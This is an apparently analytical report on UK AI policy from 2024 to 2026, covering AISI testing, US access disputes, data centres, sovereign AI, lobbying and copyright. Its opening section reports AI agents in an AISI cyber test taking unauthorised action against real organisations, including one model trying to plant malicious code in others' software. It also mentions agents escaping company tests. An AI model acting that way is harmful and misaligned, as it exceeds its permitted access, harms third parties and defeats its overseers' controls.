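
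### When AISI's own test went wrong

The government announced the *Trends Report* in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which said that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. That remained true until the summer of 2026.

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. AISI had run one challenge 122 times across several models, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. A week later, AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software that other people maintained. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and later said that it had caused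 no real-world harm (AISI, 2026).

Narayan told Parliament on 7 September about the incident and others at OpenAI and Anthropic. He stressed that all had happened in testing or development, and that AISI had allowed internet access by design. He added that existing best-practice controls and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". That remark, presumably meant to reassure MPs, also applies to AISI, which was supposed to be the government's expert on this risk but had not monitored its own test closely enough.

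AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had tightened internet access, started monitoring tests live and changed how it designed them, and it resumed most of the work. It handled the aftermath well, publishing the numbers quickly although no law required it to, and later investigating why the model had behaved as it did.

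### The access dispute of 2026

In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cyber security and the life sciences, only to a set of American organisations. AISI had not tested it. According to Jones, this was the first time Anthropic had released a model without going through the institute. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access to international partners. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic.

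Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported British fears that only Washington would end up reviewing frontier models. These fears soon looked justified when Politico revealed on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted an official who said the aim was to secure American systems first "because they're American companies".

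The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI tested Astra that month, which is consistent with such a policy only if US agencies had already finished with it. Either way, it seems unfair to attribute the decision about Mythos 5.1 to Anthropic alone. The US government had restricted foreign access to an earlier generation of the model over the summer, so Anthropic had good reason not to provoke it again.

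On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, and The Straits Times carried the story the next day in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, confirmed that AISI would keep its early access. He was "very confident" about testing the latest models but would not call the arrangement permanent. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that "when you're reliant on someone else's technology," you have to be "clear-eyed" about it.

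Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the interruption lasted 17 days, which is the time between the two press reports. The interruption for Mythos 5.1 apparently lasted more than a month.

### Agreement or compulsion

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through voluntary testing before models were released, and with drawing skilled researchers into government on lower salaries than companies pay. Other countries' institutes use its free testing software, Inspect. AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security, and in October Narayan put its technical staff at more than a hundred.

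Supporters of the voluntary approach can also point to how quickly the tests change. AISI went from The Last Ones to Zero Energy in under eight months, so a test written into law in April would have been out of date by December. This is a strong reason not to put particular tests in an Act of Parliament, but a weaker reason not to require access, because a law could oblige companies to provide a model and leave AISI to decide how to test it.

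A stronger argument for keeping testing voluntary is that it depends on trust. Companies give AISI versions of their models without safeguards and work with it on fixes. A company that expected AISI to penalise it might hand over the minimum and have its lawyers check every answer. Regulators of medicines and aircraft do get sensitive information by legal compulsion, so the problem can be solved, but they took decades to build their expertise and AISI has had three years.

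The case against testing by agreement rests on the gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed, including the lack of any guarantee that a company will act when AISI disagrees with it about safety. AISI also needs companies to invite it back, which gives it a reason to be tactful and may affect what it is willing to publish. There is no public evidence that it has softened a finding, and the Zero Energy report was probably unwelcome publicity for OpenAI's safeguards team.

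The autumn dispute only partly supports the case for compulsory testing, though it is usually cited as an argument for it. A British law would help if a company refused to cooperate, but in September the obstacle was the US government, and a company caught between the two governments would probably have obeyed Washington. Britain also could not have threatened to keep Mythos 5.1 off its market, because Anthropic was not offering it there. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's suggestion that AISI depend less on early access is more useful in that situation. They want AISI to support British testing firms and to research ways of checking what AI agents have done and who is responsible for them. This would give AISI something to offer when it cannot see the newest model, but it would not replace access to that model.

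### The letter to Burnham

AISI's directors gave their gravest public warning at the end of November. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it.

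They wrote that current safety techniques "have significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence" that these would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This limits the value of AISI's testing, which can show that a model is dangerous. If nobody knows how to make such a model safe, the remaining option is not to release it, and AISI has no power over that decision.

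Burnham had the letter published on 30 November. He also offered AISI's help to other countries. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the Budget had added £500 million for frontier testing, cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The document does not specify how much of this would go to AISI.

The latest official account of AISI's access is a parliamentary answer of 3 December, Reed and Elmore's *USA* (2026). David Reed, a Conservative MP, had asked about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, replied that AISI was on good terms with the leading developers, including Anthropic, and was still testing the most capable models before release. He did not say whether AISI had been given access to the paused model.

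## Computing power, data centres, company agreements and copyright

DSIT's third job was to get AI built and used in Britain, and it had far more money for this than for regulation or testing. In July 2024 Kyle asked Matt Clifford to write a plan. According to Whittaker's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan and government response published*, Clifford had co-founded the investment firm Entrepreneur First and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. He had also helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit.

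The government published Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025. Its 50 recommendations covered computing power, data, skills, regulation, public services and support for British AI companies. The best known was to expand the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. The resource is a group of public supercomputers that researchers and small firms can use.

Starmer endorsed the plan the same day. In the official response, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the government agreed to 47 of the 50 recommendations, though most accounts say he accepted them all. It partly agreed to two, on a copyright-cleared set of British media for training AI and on visas for AI graduates, and answered the one on copyright law by pointing to a consultation it had already launched. The 47 included six on the National Data Library, a planned collection of public data for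 researchers, but DSIT said only that it would "explore" how to take these forward.

### What "met" meant

DSIT counted 38 of the 50 recommendations as met in its January 2026 progress update, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). The industry body techUK welcomed this, but said in *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026) that the most notable progress was in planning, designating sites and setting up institutions. Work closer to everyday use, such as spreading successful pilots and helping small firms adopt AI, was still under way.

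Clifford wanted AI Growth Zones to speed up the building of data centres. DSIT had chosen five by January 2026, but said then that it still had to bring them "from designation to delivery". Clifford also wanted a unit to give Britain the largest possible stake in frontier AI. By then DSIT had created the Sovereign AI Unit, which had allocated some public computing time and given £8 million to OpenBind, a project producing data for drug discovery. The unit was not due to start its main investment phase until April 2026.

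The government made less progress on regulation, where the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) found that it had met only half of the recommendations. According to CMS (2026), the public dashboard listed copyright reform as not yet started.

The count also left out a broken promise. Clifford had asked the government to keep supporting AISI. DSIT agreed, and added that it intended to make AISI a statutory body. A year later it reported £240 million of new funding for AISI but did not mention the change in legal status. Dropping that change did not affect the government's score, because Clifford had never asked for it.

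### The public supercomputers

The plan's main programmes differ greatly in size and in how far they have got.

| Programme | Public money | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | £225 million | Most of Britain's public AI computing power | Open since July 2025 |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | £750 million | The next national machine for general science | Cancelled in August 2024, revived in June 2025 |
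| AI Growth Zones | £5 million per zone, plus discounted electricity in some | Sites able to support data centres of over 500 megawatts | Five designated |
| Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | Investment, computing time and data for British AI companies | Now in the business department |
| AI hardware | £1.1 billion | Includes £150 million to buy British chips | Committed in June 2026 |

With Isambard-AI, public AI computing power rose from 2 to 21 exaflops between 2024 and 2025, according to the UK government's infographic *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). One exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. DSIT presented the machine as progress towards the twentyfold increase, but the 2030 target is 420 exaflops, twenty times 21. The target therefore seems to start from the level already reached with Isambard-AI, which would mean that the whole increase was still to come.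 Sunak's government had ordered the machine in 2023. Labour committed £2 billion to further expansion and planned to increase the capacity of Cambridge's supercomputer sixfold by spring 2026.

In October 2023, Sunak's government chose Edinburgh as the site for a new supercomputer. Labour cancelled it in August 2024, along with other AI computing projects, saying the previous government had promised £1.3 billion without setting the money aside. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, revived the Edinburgh project in June 2025. In the meantime, DSIT had to extend the life of the city's existing supercomputer, Archer2, to November 2026.

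### AI Growth Zones and the shortage of electricity

The five zones are in Oxfordshire, North Wales, South Wales, north-east England and Lanarkshire. DSIT planned the first at Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, with a data centre that would start at 100 megawatts and might grow to 500. In November 2025 it set out how it would deal with the three barriers described in CMS's *Delivering AI Growth Zones*: planning consent, slow grid connections and energy prices. A minister said in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data Centres* (2025) that English councils may also keep all the growth in business rates from their zones for 25 years.

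Electricity is the hardest problem. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), reports that Britain has about 2 gigawatts of data centre capacity and that the government thinks it will need about 6 by 2030. It also cites a finding that power for a data centre costs four times as much in the UK as in the United States. DSIT offered discounts in Scotland and the north-east, where wind farms often produce more electricity than the cables can carry south.

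Developers can also wait years for a grid connection. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) quotes figures from the energy regulator Ofgem showing that projects totalling about 73 gigawatts were in the queue. That is about twelve times what the government says the country needs in total, so most of these projects will probably never be built, but they still delay serious ones.

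Under HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published in October 2026, developers who volunteer to meet tests on electricity bills, local investment, the environment, jobs and security can get faster grid connections if their project is "strategic". The most important projects may generate their own power while they wait, for instance with gas turbines, which is hard to reconcile with the promise of high environmental standards. The next day, Koopman (2026) pointed out in *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* that projects were also stuck in planning, which a faster connection does not fix. In November the growth minister said building would continue because data centres are "essential infrastructure", according to Chen (2026) in *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*.

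When the government announced the north-eastern zone in September 2025, it said the zone could attract up to £20 billion. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that a freedom of information request later showed this figure to be DSIT's estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. No company had committed the money. Ten large data centres there had received planning permission six months before the zone existed. EuropeanPowell advised Spotlight on Corruption, the campaign group that made the request, so is hardly neutral, but the account of the £20 billion rests on DSIT's own reply.

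The government promised 5,000 jobs from the AI Growth Zone in the north-east, and DSIT later acknowledged that the estimate came from the developer. DSIT scaled that number down to get 3,400 jobs for Lanarkshire, a figure that also appears in the UK government's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*. The Commons Library expects the £10 billion campus at Blyth, in the north-eastern zone, to create 400 permanent jobs on site, or one for every £25 million spent. Construction will temporarily employ more people, and a data centre may help businesses elsewhere, but towns that accept one expecting thousands of permanent jobs will be disappointed.

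Backers of the £8.2 billion Lanarkshire scheme promoted it as running on renewable power generated on site by 2030, but the government and the developer, DataVita, now accept that it will connect to the grid, according to AInauten's *What are Britain’s AI growth zones*, a summary of a Guardian investigation.

### Sovereign AI

Ministers used "sovereign AI" to mean that Britain should own or control some of the technology it depends on. They appointed James Wise of the venture capital firm Balderton to chair the Sovereign AI Unit. The unit's £500 million is small compared with the £6 billion that British AI companies raised from investors in 2025 alone. It can buy stakes in firms that make something other countries need, but it is too little to pay for a competitor to OpenAI.

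The hardware commitment of June 2026 follows the same reasoning. The law firm TLT (2026) reports that £150 million of it is an advance promise to buy chips from British companies. A small chip designer can show such a promise to investors before it has a product to sell. Narayan wants British firms to get "first dibs" on government contracts and has hinted at a law to stop foreign takeovers of important AI companies.

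The data centres fit this idea less well. Hersey (2025), in *UK's sovereign AI ambitions rest on foreign investment, not low regulation*, noted that much of the private money was coming from abroad. A foreign-owned data centre on British soil gives the government some legal control over the building, but the owner decides whom it serves, and most of the chips are American. Kendall set a modest aim in January 2026, when she said that Britain should not "try to outrun the US or China" on the number or size of its data centres, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*

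### AI in public services

The government's best-known AI products are the Humphrey tools, a set of programs for civil servants named after the scheming official in the television comedy *Yes Minister*. They include Redbox, which summarises documents, Consult, which sorts responses to consultations, and Minute, which takes notes of meetings. By January 2026, 1,000 officials in 22 councils were using Minute, and the NHS was using AI on a third of its chest X-rays. These gains are useful but still small or confined to particular tasks. In *Whitehall and AI*, Aiyar-Majeed and Gill recount that the National Audit Office found in 2024 that fewer than a quarter of the public bodies it surveyed had an AI strategy. They warned that nobody had clear responsibility for deciding which pilots to expand. In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinise public spending, reported that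 about 28% of central government's computer systems were old. Such systems often cannot supply the data that AI tools need.

### Agreements with the companies

DSIT signed memoranda of understanding with several AI companies. In February 2025 Anthropic agreed to explore how its Claude models could improve public services. In July OpenAI agreed to look at uses of AI in justice, security and education, to consider investing in British data centres and to share technical information with AISI. Google DeepMind signed an agreement in December that focused on scientific research. The memoranda did not oblige either side to spend money, but they gave the companies access to officials who might later become customers and gave ministers agreements to announce.

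The US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal, signed during President Trump's state visit in September 2025, was also a memorandum. The two governments promised to cooperate on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power. Alongside it, American companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain. Microsoft accounted for £22 billion of this, although about half of that was for running its operations there. In December the United States suspended work on the deal because of wider trade disputes, including one over Britain's tax on large technology companies.

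The suspension did not cancel the companies' plans, because the deal had never bound them. Costs were a bigger threat to those plans. In April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its data centre project with Nvidia and the British company Nscale, and blamed energy prices and regulation. The Guardian found that Nscale's planned supercomputer site in Essex was still being used as a scaffolding yard, according to the trade publication Capacity. The government's total of £68 billion since January 2025 is for investment "pledged", not necessarily spent.

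### Was DSIT too close to the industry?

Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (October 2026) gave the most detailed evidence for this complaint. Businesses and their trade associations accounted for 84% of ministers' meetings with outside groups about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. Ministers met two community groups, both after choosing the groups' areas as growth zones, and neither ministers nor the most senior officials met any environmental charities. AI companies also hired 38 former ministers and senior officials, including DSIT's director of AI opportunities, who joined Nscale in June 2025.

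Clifford attracted particular criticism. EuropeanPowell reports that he held investments in nearly 500 technology firms when Kyle appointed him, and that Anthropic hired him in August 2026 to lobby governments while he still chaired ARIA, from which he later resigned. A large portfolio is normal for someone whose business is funding start-ups, and there is no evidence that it changed his advice. The government could have addressed the concern by publishing a plan for managing his conflicts of interest, but it has not.

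Critics make a similar case about the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, which has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle. A former institute employee advised Kyle. The institute called for a national data library and supported the government's original plan on copyright. This shows that the institute shared ideas with ministers and had easy access to them, but it argued for these policies in public, and ministers later abandoned the copyright plan.

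Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) counted 42 recorded contacts on AI with British ministers and Scottish politicians in 2022 and almost 500 in 2025. Some increase was inevitable after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and a ministry for AI had to meet AI companies. Kyle went beyond this defence in 2024, arguing that governments should approach the largest technology firms with "humility" and use the methods of diplomacy, because these firms invest on a scale that few states can match.

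None of that explains the absence of environmental groups, which know a good deal about the electricity and water that data centres use. A government spokesperson said the government welcomed their views and that data centres should benefit nearby communities, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Says Senior UK Officials Met 137 Businesses, No Environmental Groups* (2026). Officials have also said they consulted such groups, but Smoke's *The Government Claims It Consulted Green Groups on Data Centres* (2026) found no evidence of this.

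### The copyright plan that failed

To train models, AI developers copy huge numbers of books, articles, songs and pictures. Under a 1988 law, anyone in Britain who wants to copy protected works for this purpose needs permission, except for non-commercial research. EU law also allows commercial copying unless the owner has objected. Clifford wanted British rules to be "at least as competitive" as the EU's.

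On 17 December 2024 the government proposed a system close to the EU's. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to unless the owner opted out, and they would have to disclose more about what they used. Ministers hoped to end the legal uncertainty and keep developers in Britain, since nobody can negotiate separately with millions of owners. Writers and musicians objected that they would have to monitor how their own work was used. A novelist who put a notice on her own website still could not control copies on other sites, and no reliable tool existed for opting out everywhere at once.

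More than 11,500 people and organisations responded to the consultation. Of those who used the online form, 88% wanted developers to be required to get a licence in every case and 3% supported the government's plan. The responses showed that the plan had almost no support among the people it was supposed to reconcile, but they did not measure public opinion, because people with strong feelings are more likely to respond.

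The dispute moved to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which dealt mostly with other matters. Baroness Kidron, a film director and independent peer, proposed that AI companies be required to disclose which works they had used. She argued that copyright owners could not otherwise enforce their existing rights. The Lords repeatedly voted for versions of this proposal in the first half of 2025, and the Commons removed them each time. The Lords gave way in June. The resulting Act left copyright law unchanged but required the government to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months.

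In its March 2026 report, the government said it no longer preferred the opt-out plan and proposed no law to replace it. A developer therefore still needs permission to train a commercial model on copyrighted work in Britain, though not abroad, and has no general duty to reveal what it used. In November 2025, the High Court ruled in the Getty case that Stability AI's finished model was not itself an unlawful copy, because it did not store the pictures it was trained on.

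Ministers made the failure more likely by backing a copyright exception with an opt-out before anyone had shown that the opt-out could work. They asked artists, who were organised and famous, to accept a definite loss in return for investment that might never come, and that high electricity prices would have discouraged anyway. Ministers delivered neither the exception developers wanted nor the transparency artists wanted. A modest scheme survives, the Creative Content Exchange, where museums and archives can license digital copies of their collections. DSIT was testing this marketplace with 12 institutions in January 2026.

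### From safety to growth?

Hersey (March 2026) argued in *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* that national capability and growth had overtaken safety. The £2 billion for public computing was more than eight times AISI's £240 million, but this gap seems weak evidence of a change in priorities. Sunak, whom many people remember as putting safety first, had promised thirteen times as much for computing as he first gave his AI taskforce. Supercomputers cost more than researchers under any policy, and AISI's funding and staff grew under Labour.

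Ministers' language did change. Starmer introduced the Action Plan as a way to make Britain an "AI superpower", and AISI's new name a month later suggested a focus on national security. By August 2026, after AI agents had broken out of company tests, Narayan was telling the Financial Times that the government rejected "tech boosterism" and would regulate "material risks". According to TLT, though, his first priorities were chips and AI-powered drones, and the risks he named included economic sovereignty.

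The promises ministers dropped are the clearest evidence of a shift. In January 2025 DSIT promised, in the same document, twenty times more computing power, a consultation on a law for the most powerful models and a statutory footing for AISI. It committed £2 billion to computing power but never held the consultation or put AISI on a statutory footing.
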